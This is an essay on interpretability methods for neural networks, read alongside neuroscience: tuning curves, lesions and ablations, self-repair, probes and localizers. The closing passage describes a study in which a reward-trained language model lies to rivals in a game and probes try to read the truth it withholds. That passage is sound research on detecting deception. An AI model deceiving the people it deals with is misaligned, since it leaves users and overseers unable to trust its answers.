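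Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) used this kind of check in *Zoom In*, on units in InceptionV1 that seemed to detect curves. They first tested the units on artificial curves and found that each responded only near its preferred orientation, and not strongly to straight lines or sharp corners. They then examined the weights and found that the units received positive weights from earlier curve detectors with similar orientations and negative weights from those with opposite ones. Finally, they set the weights of new units by hand in the same pattern, and these units behaved much like the originals.

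Checking a unit's incoming weights gives much stronger evidence than a tuning curve alone. A coincidence in the test pictures could make a unit look like a curve detector, but it would not also give the unit the incoming weights of one. The check works only if the researcher already understands the earlier units, and it is harder when each of them responds to several unrelated things. It also doesn't show what the rest of the network does with the unit's output. Finding that out requires an intervention or a study of the outgoing weights.

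### Automated descriptions

Language models now describe more units and features than any person could. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 feed-forward units of an older model, GPT-2 XL. GPT-4 then used each description to predict the unit's activations on other passages, and the description's score was based on how closely these predictions correlated with the real activations. Most descriptions scored poorly, and just over 1,000 units, or about 0.3 percent, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8.

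A written description of a unit, such as "dates", is like a tuning curve in that both predict the unit's response from some property of the input, and both can fail when the inputs change. A description based on the inputs that activate the unit most strongly covers only the peak of the curve. Even a correlation of 0.8 between predicted and actual activations leaves 36 percent of the variance unexplained, and some of that may lie in moderate activations that the description does not cover.

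The main difference is who chooses the property. Hubel and Wiesel had to think of orientation, partly prompted by a glass slide, before they could plot responses against it. A language model can propose properties that no researcher had in mind, such as a certain kind of legal phrase. But a sentence describing a unit usually gives no equivalent of the curve's width or slope, so it can't show whether the unit responds half as strongly to a bare year as to a full date. Even a description that predicts activations well is not evidence that the network uses the unit. Researchers need to remove or change the unit to find that out, as they do after plotting a tuning curve.

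### Whether to keep tuning curves

Someone who could measure and change everything in a network would still want to know how its activations depend on properties of the input, such as the angle of a line or the tone of a sentence, and would have to compare the activations with those properties to find out. Plotting responses against a property therefore passes the full-access test. But the habit of plotting them for one cell at a time, with a few stimuli chosen in advance, comes in large part from the limits of electrodes.

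AI researchers should replace the traditional tuning curve with one that covers the whole range of activations, as their choice of examples should. They should plot curves for directions and groups of units as well as for single units, and check the curves against the weights where they understand the earlier layer.

Interpretability researchers should drop the selectivity index as a measure of importance, because they can measure how much a unit matters by removing it, both alone and together with others like it. The index is still a quick way to choose which units to test first.

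## Lesions and ablations

Removing part of a system to see what stops working is one of the oldest ways to find out what the part does. Neurologists began studying people with brain damage for this purpose in the nineteenth century, long before anyone could record from a single neuron. Interpretability researchers do something similar when they ablate a unit, a layer or an attention head. Unlike neurologists, they can choose exactly what to remove and can put it back afterwards, but they often reason from the damage in much the same way.

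### What neuropsychologists infer from damage

A stroke may leave someone unable to do one task but still good at another. Neuropsychologists call this a single dissociation. It is weak evidence that the brain handles the two tasks separately, because the lost task may be harder. A double dissociation, in which a second patient shows the opposite pattern, is stronger evidence. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* gives a classic example from reading. Patient KT could read all the regular words and made-up words in a test, but only 47 percent of irregular words, such as "pint", which does not rhyme with "tint". Patient WB could read 90 percent of real words but not even the simplest made-up ones. Some psychologists concluded that the brain has one module for the rules of pronunciation and another for whole words.

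*Double Dissociation Without Modularity* (Plaut, 1995) challenged this kind of inference with a network that worked out the meanings of written words. Concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words, so they benefited more from the network's recurrent connections and depended less on its forward connections. Damage to the forward connections mainly impaired abstract words, and damage to the recurrent connections mainly impaired concrete words. Random damage to just one of these sets of connections could also produce either deficit. Both kinds of word used the same network, although the usual inference from these deficits would be that each kind had its own module.

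In *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization*, McClelland and Lupyan produced opposite deficits in another way. They trained a single network to form the past tense of English verbs, and it got every regular and irregular verb right. When they removed 80 percent of the connections before training, the network learned 75 percent of the regular verbs but only 22 percent of the irregular ones. They also trained an undamaged network on examples that often lacked the regular ending, as if a child had failed to hear the faint "d" in "loved", and it got 38 percent of the regular verbs and 97 percent of the irregular ones right.

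Chance can also produce apparent double dissociations. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes them in a network with only one mechanism and explains them as the two tails of a bell curve. If researchers damage a network at random many times, a few cases will spare one task and a few will spare the other. Anyone who sees only the most striking cases may mistake them for evidence of modules.

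Bullinaria thinks the traditional inference is safer than these examples suggest. In small networks, a single neuron can act as a module. In larger networks that distribute processing over many units, Bullinaria found mostly single dissociations, with regular words surviving damage better than irregular ones. The main exception was when the irregular words were common and the regular ones rare. Bullinaria also considers the disagreement with Plaut largely terminological, since the two sets of connections in Plaut's network did have somewhat different roles.

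AI researchers don't need to settle this dispute, because they are not limited to a few unusual patients. They can damage thousands of copies of a network, check whether a pair of opposite cases is typical, and examine the connections directly. A double dissociation still shows that two tasks depend on different parts to different degrees, but not that each part does only one of the tasks.

### When silencing and destruction give different answers

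Neuroscientists who work with animals can choose where to intervene, but their results may depend on how long the intervention lasts. *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations* (Otchy, Wolff and colleagues, 2015) compared sudden, temporary silencing with permanent lesions. Otchy and colleagues trained rats to press a lever twice, usually 700 milliseconds apart, and each rat developed its own precise sequence of movements. Earlier experiments had shown that rats keep this skill after their motor cortex is destroyed. But when Otchy and colleagues used a drug to silence a small part of the motor cortex in five trained rats, performance collapsed. Stimulating the area with light also disrupted the skill. After the drug experiment, they destroyed the motor cortex of one of the five rats, and ten days after the operation it performed as well as before.

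The researchers found the same conflict in zebra finches, songbirds whose males learn a courtship song. An area called Nif sends signals to HVC, which controls the timing of the song. Birds with Nif destroyed on both sides sang almost normally when they started singing again two days later. Birds with Nif temporarily silenced by a drug usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds. The same dose just above Nif had no such effect, so the drug had probably not spread to HVC.

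To find out why the results differed, Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side of the brain while recording from HVC. Activity in HVC dropped immediately, and some of the first songs were badly degraded. The song was back to normal by the second day, and HVC's usual pattern of activity returned by the third. They also simulated HVC as a chain of neurons, each setting off the next. Removing the input from Nif often stopped the activity partway along the chain, but it reached the end again once the neurons had adjusted their firing thresholds.

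Otchy and colleagues call Nif's role in adult song permissive, because HVC normally needs input from Nif to work but does not get the song's pattern from it. An instructive area would supply information or a computation that the rest of the system lacks. Someone who only silenced Nif might think it was instructive. In *Brain Manipulation Studies May Produce Spurious Links to Behavior* (Reardon, 2015), the study's senior author, Bence Ölveczky, warns that researchers have to be more careful as their tools for manipulating the brain become more precise.

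Permanent lesions can mislead as well. *Dissociating instructive from permissive roles of brain circuits* points out that an animal may recover because the destroyed area was never directly involved, or because another area has taken over. *Methods matter* gives an example of the second. Two areas of the primate brain can each trigger rapid eye movements. Animals that lose either area have only temporary trouble with these movements, but those that lose both have lasting trouble.

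### What full access changes

Many weaknesses of lesion studies come from limited access. Strokes and accidents determine which parts of a person's brain are damaged, and researchers rarely have test results from before the injury. Targeting is coarse even in animals. According to *What can we learn from inactivation studies?*, experimenters must balance the risk of missing some of the target against that of affecting its neighbours, and the tissue they miss may be enough to preserve some of the behaviour. Otchy and colleagues tried to destroy Nif with an electric current in 11 birds, but destroyed more than 80 percent of it in only four.

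An AI researcher can avoid these problems by changing only the activations of interest. A network also can't recover over several days the way HVC did unless the researcher retrains it.

Even someone who could read every activation would need to change one to find out what depends on it, because two activations can rise together without either affecting the other. Intervention therefore passes the full-access test, but accidental, coarse and irreversible damage does not. The results of interventions need careful interpretation however much access researchers have, as the transistor lesions showed.

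Full access also helps with the problem that Otchy and colleagues found. Removing a component from a network changes the input to later components, just as silencing Nif changed the input to HVC. But an AI researcher can hold the later components at their original values. Suppose that component A normally adds 3 to the score of the right answer and component B adds 1, but B adds 2 when A is missing. Removing A lowers the score from 4 to 2, so A's total effect is 2. If the researcher also holds B at 1, the score falls from 4 to 1, so A's direct effect is 3. Otchy and colleagues had no way to keep HVC's activity normal while they silenced Nif.

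### Four ways to replace an activation

Researchers who ablate a component have to decide what to put in its place. The four usual choices answer different questions:

| Intervention | New value | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | What happens if the component outputs nothing? |
| Mean ablation | The component's average over many inputs | What happens if its output no longer depends on the input? |
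| Resample ablation | Its value on another input, picked at random | What happens if its output is realistic but unrelated to this input? |
| Activation patching | Its value on another input, chosen to differ in a known way | How much of the difference between the two inputs' results passes through this component? |

Setting a unit's activation to zero can introduce a value that the network never produces in normal use. Suppose the activation always lies between 8 and 10, and a later unit subtracts 9 from it. The later unit normally gets a result between −1 and 1. If a researcher sets the first unit to zero, the result is −9, which never occurred in training. The network may then fail because of this unfamiliar value rather than because it has lost the information the first unit carried.

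Mean ablation would give the later unit a value near zero, which is much safer here. But an average can also be unnatural, as with the unit whose activation is always 0 or 10 and averages 5. Resample ablation uses a value the component really produces, though it may not fit the rest of the network's activity. For example, one attention head may supply a name from another sentence while the other heads still process the original sentence. Activation patching reduces such conflicts if the two inputs are nearly the same, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The Eiffel Tower is in Rome". However, changing only one component can still create a combination that no real input would produce.

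### Artificial aphasias

Aphasia is a loss of language ability caused by brain damage. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) damaged language models and looked for the same symptoms. They used five models with about a billion weights each, from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families. Each lesion set all the weights in one part of one layer to zero, or a random 25, 50 or 75 percent of them. A layer has seven parts, four for attention and three for the feed-forward calculation.

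The experiment covered 2,528 lesions. The damaged models responded to 20 prompts testing free writing, repetition, and comprehension of words and sentences, producing 112,426 scored outputs. Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked each output for symptoms such as unclear meaning, missing function words and false starts. When asked to describe a scene, one damaged model just repeated the sentence "The boy is pushing the girl". Roll and colleagues scored 6,000 samples of human language in the same way, 5,000 of them from people with aphasia.

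About 59 percent of outputs had at least one symptom after feed-forward damage, and 57 percent after attention damage. The kinds of symptom differed slightly. Feed-forward damage led to more vague or off-topic text and more stock phrases, while attention damage did relatively more harm to fluency and word forms. Damage to early layers caused most of the problems with grammar and meaning. False starts and similar symptoms were most common after damage about 60 percent of the way through the network, and damage beyond 70 percent had almost no effect.

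The damaged models did not closely resemble people with aphasia. Repetitive loops appeared in 43.4 percent of the models' outputs and 10.9 percent of the human samples, though some of the looping came from a setting that made the models always choose the most probable token. Difficulty finding words appeared in 0.3 percent of the models' outputs and 22.2 percent of the human samples. In a smaller set of texts that speech specialists rated directly, 50 of the 306 human samples matched a classical aphasia syndrome, but none of the 255 model samples did. Roll and colleagues conclude that the symptoms of human aphasia depend on how the brain learns and processes language, and do not follow automatically from damage to any language system.

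Replacing weights with their average instead of zero gave similar results, so the choice of zero does not explain the main findings. Model size mattered more. In a model with 7 billion weights, ablation in a single layer caused no detectable symptoms, and ablating pairs of components had little effect. Damaging several layers at once brought the symptoms back. Zeroing 25 percent of one feed-forward component across these layers produced repetitive loops in 41 percent of outputs, compared with 2 percent for one of the attention components.

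Damaging the larger model one layer at a time had little measured effect on its language. This is more likely because the layers are redundant than because none of them matters much, though a test designed for obvious language problems may also miss small effects. Random damage makes sense for comparing models with stroke patients, but it is a poor way to find out what a particular component does, because it disrupts all of the component's functions at once.

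### Self-repair and hidden backups

Researchers have studied self-repair most closely in GPT-2 Small, using sentences like the one about Mary and John at the store. Three attention heads, known as name movers, play a large part in supplying the right name. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that the intact model made the right name about 13 times as probable as the wrong one, a margin of 2.57 in natural logarithms. When they removed all three name movers, the ratio fell only to about 10, a margin of 2.29.

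After the name movers were removed, eight other heads compensated for most of the loss, and their direct contribution to the margin rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. A researcher who tested only one group would therefore underestimate the importance of both.

Normalization can also contribute to self-repair. A transformer repeatedly rescales its vectors to a standard size, so when one part of a vector disappears, the rest grows. For example, a vector with entries 3 and 4 has length 5, and dividing by the length turns the 4 into 0.8. Without the 3, the length is 4, and the 4 becomes 1. Rushing and Nanda (2024) attributed some of the self-repair they found to this effect and some to a few units that had been opposing the removed component.

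Hu and colleagues compare self-repair to the songbird experiment because in both, the result of an intervention depends partly on how the rest of the system responds. But the errors go in opposite directions. Silencing Nif stopped HVC from working properly, which made Nif seem more important to the song than it was. When the name movers are removed, other heads compensate, so the name movers seem less important than they are.

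Gong and colleagues designed conditional co-ablation to find such backups. The researcher first chooses a set of primary components, S. For every other component u, the method calculates

growth of u = (effect of removing u when S is absent) − (effect of removing u when S is present)

A head whose removal has an effect of 0.1 with S present and 0.9 with S absent scores 0.8. A head with an effect of 2 in both cases is important but scores 0 because it is not a backup for S. The method measures effects on the probabilities of all possible next tokens, so the researcher doesn't have to specify the right answer. Neuroscientists used a similar comparison to learn how the two sides of the mouse's motor cortex support each other, but an AI researcher can repeat it for every head in the model.

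Gong and colleagues tested whether co-ablation could pick out the eight known backups from 141 heads. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head, so guessing would score 0.5. Co-ablation scored 0.941, compared with 0.603 for ablating one head at a time and 0.665 for the best method that used only the intact model. Some of the heads that co-ablation ranked highest were still false alarms.

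Two further tests support the result. Gong and colleagues replaced the three name movers with other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, and the score fell to about 0.40, so the method does not respond to just any large disturbance. They also removed the name movers while holding the eight highest-ranked heads at their original outputs, which stopped these heads from compensating. This lowered the margin by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for randomly chosen heads, although that second figure varied widely.

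The evidence from other behaviours is weaker. Co-ablation scores rose with independently measured repair in 11 of 12 tests, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. The method also requires the researcher to already know the primary components.

Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, consider many combinations of deletions instead of choosing a primary set. They weight each combination in proportion to p/(1 − p), where p is the network's accuracy on the task after those deletions. An accuracy of 0.95 therefore counts 19 times as much as one of 0.5. A unit is important if the combinations with high weights consistently keep it or consistently remove it. In a small network that predicted the features of animals, many units with high activations had little importance. The number of combinations doubles with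 each added unit, so larger networks require approximations.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that researchers have misunderstood self-repair because they usually compare only two states, with and without a component. They used pairs of statements that differ in a single fact, one true and one false. If a unit has the activation a on the statement the model is reading and a′ on its partner, its midpoint and contrast are

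m = (a + a′)/2

Δ = a′ − a

Setting the unit to any value v then gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ

The dose is +1 at the unit's original activation, −1 at the partner's activation and 0 at the midpoint between them. Doses between −1 and +1 keep the activation within the pair's natural range.

Take a unit with an activation of 4 on a true statement and −2 on its false partner. The midpoint is 1 and the contrast is −6, so setting the unit to zero gives

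λ = 2(1 − 0)/(−6) = −1/3

This is within the natural range, but it is a third of the way from the midpoint to the partner's activation. Now suppose the activations are 4 and 2. The midpoint is 3 and the contrast is −2, so zero gives

λ = 2(3 − 0)/(−2) = −3

The same operation now moves the unit three times as far past the midpoint as the false statement would. If the model reads the false statement instead, the contrast is +2 and the dose is +3, which exaggerates the signal for "false". Setting the unit to zero for both statements removes the difference between them but also pushes the unit to a level that neither statement produces.

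Mean ablation gives an average dose of about 0 if true and false statements are equally common. But the dose for a single pair can be large if the pair's contrast is small, and Ahmad and colleagues found absolute doses of up to 5.1. With resample ablation, the dose depends on which statement supplies the new value. If the original statement is true, a value from another true statement may leave the activation almost unchanged, while a value from a false one may reverse the signal. Activation patching between the two statements in a pair gives a dose of exactly −1, and a researcher can choose any intermediate dose by moving the activation only part of the way.

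Ahmad and colleagues tested four models with 7 to 9 billion weights, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families. In each model, they found one or two units (the core) that accounted for 53 to 57 percent of its preference for the right answer. They then gave the core a series of doses. At each dose, they measured the contribution of later units and directions by swapping in the value each one took on the partner statement, with the core under the matching dose, and recording how much the preference for the right answer fell.

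Within the natural range, the contributions followed a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here E is the contribution to the right answer, "own" is the part that does not depend on the core, and γ is the slope. Of the 81 units and directions that the core could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Ahmad and colleagues call 52 of these counterweights because their slope was negative, so their contribution rose as the core's signal weakened. The other 16, which they call relays, passed the core's signal on.

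Suppose a counterweight contributes 0.2 on its own and has a slope of −0.8. In the intact model, where the dose is +1, it contributes −0.6, which works against the right answer. At a dose of −1/3, it contributes about +0.47. A researcher who compared only the intact model with zero ablation might think a dormant backup had switched on, although the unit's contribution had the same linear relationship to dose throughout.

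Ahmad and colleagues fitted the lines using doses of +1, 0 and −1, then predicted the contributions at +½ and −½ with a typical error of at most 9 percent of a unit's range of responses. Because these doses lie between the fitted ones, the test confirms that the response is smooth but can't rule out a gentle curve. Beyond a dose of −1, the contributions levelled off and the lines no longer fitted. A deletion that gives a dose of −3 can therefore produce a response that is weak evidence of the model's normal behaviour.

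The weights also partly predict the strength of the coupling. For each later unit or direction, Ahmad and colleagues compared what the core writes into the model's vectors with what that unit or direction reads from them. Closer matches tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82 in the four models. The comparison predicts which slopes will be steep, but not their exact values or signs. It also misses effects that pass through attention patterns.

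### Are the backups recruited or already active?

Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant components that a deletion activates. Ahmad and colleagues think that the compensation is already built into the intact model and that deletion only reveals it. Both groups agree that some components contribute more when others are missing, but they disagree about whether those components start doing something new.

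The evidence from GPT-2 Small favours Ahmad and colleagues' account. They found that seven of the ten later heads they could test responded linearly when they changed the signal from two of the name movers, and all seven were counterweights. Gong and colleagues' measurements fit this account fairly well. The known backups already contributed 0.57 to the margin before any deletion, so as a group they were not dormant, and their contribution rose further as the researchers removed more name movers.

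Some components elsewhere may still be dormant. Gong and colleagues proved that measurements of the intact model can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component, which is a good reason to use co-ablation. Ahmad and colleagues accept that such a backup would contradict their account and that they haven't ruled it out. Apart from the test on GPT-2 Small, they studied only true-or-false judgements, and they selected components whose weights already linked them to words about truth or falsity. A fair test would take components with almost no effect in the intact model and increase the dose in small steps. A dormant backup would do nothing until the dose reached some threshold, whereas a counterweight would respond from the start.

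### Whether to keep deletion

AI researchers should stop treating the result of a deletion as the final evidence of what a component does. A small effect may mean only that other components compensated, and a large one may occur because the deletion introduced a value the network never normally encounters. Deletion is still a quick way to find components worth studying further, and it is the right test for someone who plans to remove a component permanently, for example to make a model smaller.

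To explain behaviour, researchers should replace deletion with graded, matched intervention. They should choose pairs of inputs that differ only in the property of interest, move an activation in several steps from its value on one input towards its value on the other, and measure how later components respond. If they suspect that another component compensates for the change, they can hold that component at its original value or remove it as well. They should also report how much any zero, mean or resample ablation changed the activation, because two studies that seem to use the same method may have disturbed the network by very different amounts.

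Matched pairs are easy to write for a true-or-false question but much harder for an essay or a long conversation, where changing one property may change many others. In those cases, researchers can compare several replacement values drawn from similar inputs. If the component seems important with only some of them, a single figure for its importance would be misleading.

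## Brain imaging, decoding and probes

Researchers use ablation and patching to change a network and observe the effects. Many interpretability researchers, however, only read a network's activations, using methods that neuroscientists developed largely for brain scans. Neuroscientists can scan a healthy volunteer's brain but can rarely intervene on it, so they use these methods to look for activity that correlates with what the person is seeing or doing.

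### What an fMRI signal is

An fMRI scanner measures blood oxygen, and Koc, Rakowski and colleagues (2026) explain in *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations* why it changes with neural activity. When the neurons in one place become more active, they use 10 to 15 percent more oxygen, but local blood flow rises by 30 to 50 percent, so the blood there becomes richer in oxygen. This typically changes the scanner's signal by less than 1 percent. The signal peaks four to six seconds after the activity and takes about 12 to 20 seconds to return to its starting level, so the scan merges many spikes into one slow rise. It also merges the activity of more than 100,000 neurons in a two-millimetre cube, or about 400,000 by the higher density estimate in *Forging a path to mesoscopic imaging success*.

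In a typical experiment, a volunteer taps their fingers for 30 seconds, rests for 30 seconds and repeats the cycle. For each cube of tissue, the researcher fits the model

Y = Xβ + ε

where Y is the signal over time, X the response expected from the timing of the task, β the strength of that response and ε the remaining noise. If β is reliably above zero, the cube's signal rises with tapping. Because the experimenter decides when the volunteer taps, this is good evidence that the task changes the signal. It is not evidence that the volunteer needs this part of the brain to tap. To find that out, someone would have to change the activity and watch the fingers.

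Most imaging studies of healthy people only relate brain activity to tasks, but researchers and surgeons can sometimes intervene on the brain directly. Surgeons can stimulate a patient's exposed cortex during an operation, and *Characterising the Diffusion Functional Signature of Negative BOLD With Interleaved TMS‐fMRI* combined scanning with magnetic pulses through the skull.

Even the link between the signal and neural activity is uncertain. In *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* (Epp, Castrillón and colleagues, 2025), 40 volunteers did mental arithmetic and other tasks while the researchers measured both the BOLD signal and the tissue's oxygen use. In about 40 percent of the cubes where the signal changed significantly, oxygen use changed in the opposite direction. The tissue there met its needs mainly by changing how much oxygen it took from the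 blood, while blood flow changed little.

AI researchers have borrowed the analyses that neuroscientists apply to the scans. They have no reason to imitate the scanning itself, because the activations in a network are what they want to measure.

### Pattern decoding and linear probes

Researchers once looked mainly at whether the average signal in a region went up or down. As *Individualizing Representational Similarity Analysis* explains, pattern analysis also uses the differences between cubes. Suppose two cubes give readings of 3 and 1 when a volunteer sees a face, and 1 and 3 when they see a house. The average is 2 both times, but the pattern distinguishes faces from houses. In pattern decoding, a researcher trains a classifier on some of the scans, then tests whether it can use the remaining scans to predict what the person saw.

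A linear probe does the same with a network's activations. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the products and a constant b, and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1/(1 + exp(−(w · x + b)))

With weights of 1 and −1 and a constant of 0, the face pattern above gives a total of 2 and a probability of 0.88 for "face". The house pattern gives a total of −2 and a probability of 0.12. Training adjusts the probe's weights while the network's weights stay fixed. Researchers often evaluate a probe with the same kind of ranking score that Gong and colleagues used for backup heads, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

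Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that a probe needs labelled examples, so it can find only the concepts a researcher already had in mind. A powerful probe may also learn the property from its training examples, even when the layer has done little to compute it. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed control tasks to detect this. For a probe that reads parts of speech, the control is to give every word in the vocabulary a random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. The network can't have learned these labels, so the probe can succeed only by memorizing each word's label. If this kind of probe scores 97 percent on parts of speech and 94 percent on random labels, the 97 percent is weak evidence about the layer. It would be much better evidence if the random-label score were 60 percent.

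A control task checks how much the probe can learn by itself. Comparison with randomized networks checks how much the network's training contributed, and it made many of BERT's probe results look unremarkable. Even when a probe passes both checks, the network may not use the information the probe decodes.

### Representational similarity on three inputs

Representational similarity analysis doesn't require labels. Take a layer of four units and its activations for three pictures:

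| Picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Dog | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Car | 0 | 2 | 4 | 2 |

A common measure of how much two patterns differ, used for example in *Deep Supervised, but Not Unsupervised, Models May Explain IT Cortical Representation*, is 1 minus their correlation. Every pattern here has an average of 2. Subtracting it leaves (2, 0, −2, 0) for the cat and (1, 1, −1, −1) for the dog. The products of matching entries add up to 4, and dividing by √(8 × 4), which adjusts for the size of the two patterns, gives a correlation of 0.71. The difference is therefore 0.29. The same steps for the other pairs complete the matrix:

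| | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0.29 | 2 |
| Dog | 0.29 | 0 | 1.71 |
| Car | 2 | 1.71 | 0 |

A second example network has only three units, with activations of (5, 1, 0) for the cat, (4, 2, 0) for the dog and (0, 1, 5) for the car. Its differences are 0.06 for cat and dog, 1.79 for cat and car, and 1.94 for dog and car. These correlate at 0.97 with the first network's differences, although no unit in one network has a counterpart in the other. Three pairs are far too few for a real comparison. The study of cortical representation used 96 pictures, which form 4,560 pairs.

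The result depends on the measure of difference, and *THINGSvision*, a software package for such comparisons, offers several measures. Doubling the dog's four activations in the first network leaves the correlations unchanged but increases the straight-line distance between cat and dog from 2 to 4.9, nearly as large as the 5.7 between cat and car.

The matrix also gives most weight to whatever varies most. For the last layer of Lampinen and colleagues' network, it would mainly reflect the easy question and barely show the hard one.

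### Localizers and "language units"

The exact location of the brain's language areas varies from person to person, so neuroscientists find them in each person with a functional localizer, a short experiment that contrasts two conditions. For language, they compare the signal when the person reads sentences with the signal when the person reads strings of made-up words.

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, did this with 18 language models. They presented 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and recorded every position in the vector after each block. That makes 131,072 "units" in a model with 32 blocks and vectors of 4,096 numbers. For each unit they calculated

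t = (mean for sentences − mean for non-words)/√(s₁²/240 + s₂²/240)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations in the two conditions. They then took the units with the highest values, usually the top 1 percent. Any network has a top 1 percent, whether or not it has specialized units, so the ranking alone establishes very little.

AlKhamissi and colleagues therefore removed the units in ten of the models. Removing even the top 0.125 percent clearly lowered scores on three language tests, while removing the same number of random units had little effect. Without its top 1 percent, the model Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool" and a run of "fool"s. It finished the sentence correctly when the researchers removed random units instead. The localizer for reasoning found specialized units in only three of the ten models, and the one for understanding other people's thoughts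 found them in only four.

*Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) offers another explanation for the damage to language. Some positions in a model's vectors have unusually large values, and setting those to zero disrupts the model regardless of what they represent. A localizer may pick out these outliers. Few randomly chosen units are outliers, so units with similarly large activations would be a fairer control.

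The localizer's advantage over random selection also depends on how many units are removed. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), removing the localizer's top 0.5 percent of units for grammar had an average effect of 5.3 percent on a grammar test, against 1.0 percent for random units. Most of this advantage disappeared when 5 percent of units were removed, with effects of 15.2 percent for the localizer's units and 12.7 percent for random ones.

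*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025) tested localizers for other abilities on 11 language models and five that also process pictures. One localizer contrasted ten stories about people with false beliefs with ten about out-of-date photographs. The other contrasted hard and easy sums. Removing the units a localizer ranked highest did not do significantly more damage than removing random ones. On a mathematics test, removing the *least* active units did the most harm. Removing the "mathematics" units also harmed the understanding of false beliefs more than removing the units picked by the false-belief localizer.

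Researchers with access to the network can select units by their effect instead of their response. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, wrote pairs of problems that differ slightly but have different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. They estimated each unit's effect as

(activation on the second problem − activation on the first) × gradient

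where the gradient measures how strongly a small change in the activation shifts the model's preference between the two answers. This approximates the result of patching every unit separately, at a fraction of the cost.

Han and colleagues applied this to 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning, using six models with 24 to 123 billion weights. They then replaced the activations of the top 0.1 percent of units for one task with the values those units had on the alternative problem. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percent on other tasks of the same kind and by 2.5 percent on tasks of a different kind. GPT-2, which can't do the reasoning tasks, showed only a division between language and everything else, so shared vocabulary probably doesn't explain the finer divisions in the larger models.

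These models were larger than most in the localizer studies, and the tasks were different, so the selection method may not fully explain the better result. Researchers also have to choose how to measure effect. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for Chinese-selective and English-selective units in 17 models. Removing the Chinese units hurt Chinese more than English in all 17, but removing the English units hurt English more than Chinese in only five. Which language could be isolated, and how cleanly, depended on the measure of importance.

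### Information that is readable but not used

Finding information in a system with a localizer, probe or similarity matrix does not show that the system uses it, although researchers are tempted to infer that it does. Hu and colleagues distinguish between information that someone could decode from a system and information that the system's later stages actually decode. They cite Grootswagers and colleagues (2018), who decoded an object's category from activity across much of the human visual system but found that only some of that activity predicted how people categorized the object.

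A thought experiment shows how the two can differ. Imagine a network that sorts photographs into cows and camels. In every photograph it has seen, the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand. One layer has two units. S is 1 for a cow's shape and 0 for a camel's, and G is 1 for grass and 0 for sand. The network's score for "cow" is

4S − 2

so the answer is "cow" when S is 1, and G has no effect.

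A researcher trains one probe to read the animal and another to read the ground. Both get the same activations and, because the two properties always occur together, the same labels. Training therefore produces the same probe twice, for example S + G − 1, where a positive total means both "cow" and "grass". This probe is always right about both properties, so the researcher can't tell from its accuracy that the network ignores the ground.

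Intervening on S and G shows which one the answer depends on. For a cow on grass, S and G are both 1 and the score is 2. If the researcher changes G to 0, the score is still 2. If the researcher restores G and changes S to 0, the score drops to −2 and the answer becomes "camel".

In a real network, the two properties may be spread over thousands of units, and the researcher won't know in advance which direction corresponds to which property. Removing the direction that the probe reads can mislead them. Here that direction weights S and G equally, so removing it turns (1, 1) into (0, 0). The answer flips to "camel", and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the network relies on grass. A better test is to find or make a photograph of the same cow on sand, see how the activations change, and patch only that change into the original run. The answer then stays "cow". Interventions therefore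 also depend on good data, because the researcher needs inputs that have one property without the other.

Two studies from 2021 showed that probes can read information from a language model that the model doesn't necessarily use. Ravichander and colleagues trained models on tasks that did not require certain linguistic properties, and found that probes could read those properties anyway. Elazar and colleagues removed a property from a model's activations by training a probe, deleting the direction it used, and repeating this until new probes failed. They then measured how much worse the model predicted words, and found that a probe's accuracy did not reliably indicate how much the model needed the property. Elazar's procedure gives much better evidence of use than a probe's score, but it can also delete other information that is correlated with the property.

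### Probes on changed data

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) created a real case of two properties that always occur together. In each round of a game, the prompt gives a language model a secret number, 0 or 1, and either an ally or a rival then asks for it. The model is supposed to tell allies the secret number and rivals the other one. After training with rewards, a version of Gemma-2-9B lied to rivals every time.

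Jayabahu trained a probe on rounds with allies to read the secret number from the model's activations, then tested it on rounds with rivals. Its ranking score was 0.006, far below chance. Probes trained on both kinds of round scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the low score does not show that the model had hidden or lost the truth. With allies, the true number and the required answer are identical, so the first probe could just as well have learned to read the required answer. When scored against the required answer, it got 0.994.

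The second kind of probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of separating the labels. The secret number also appears in the prompt, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of it. Jayabahu says explicitly that the experiment concerns what a probe measures, not whether the model uses the information.

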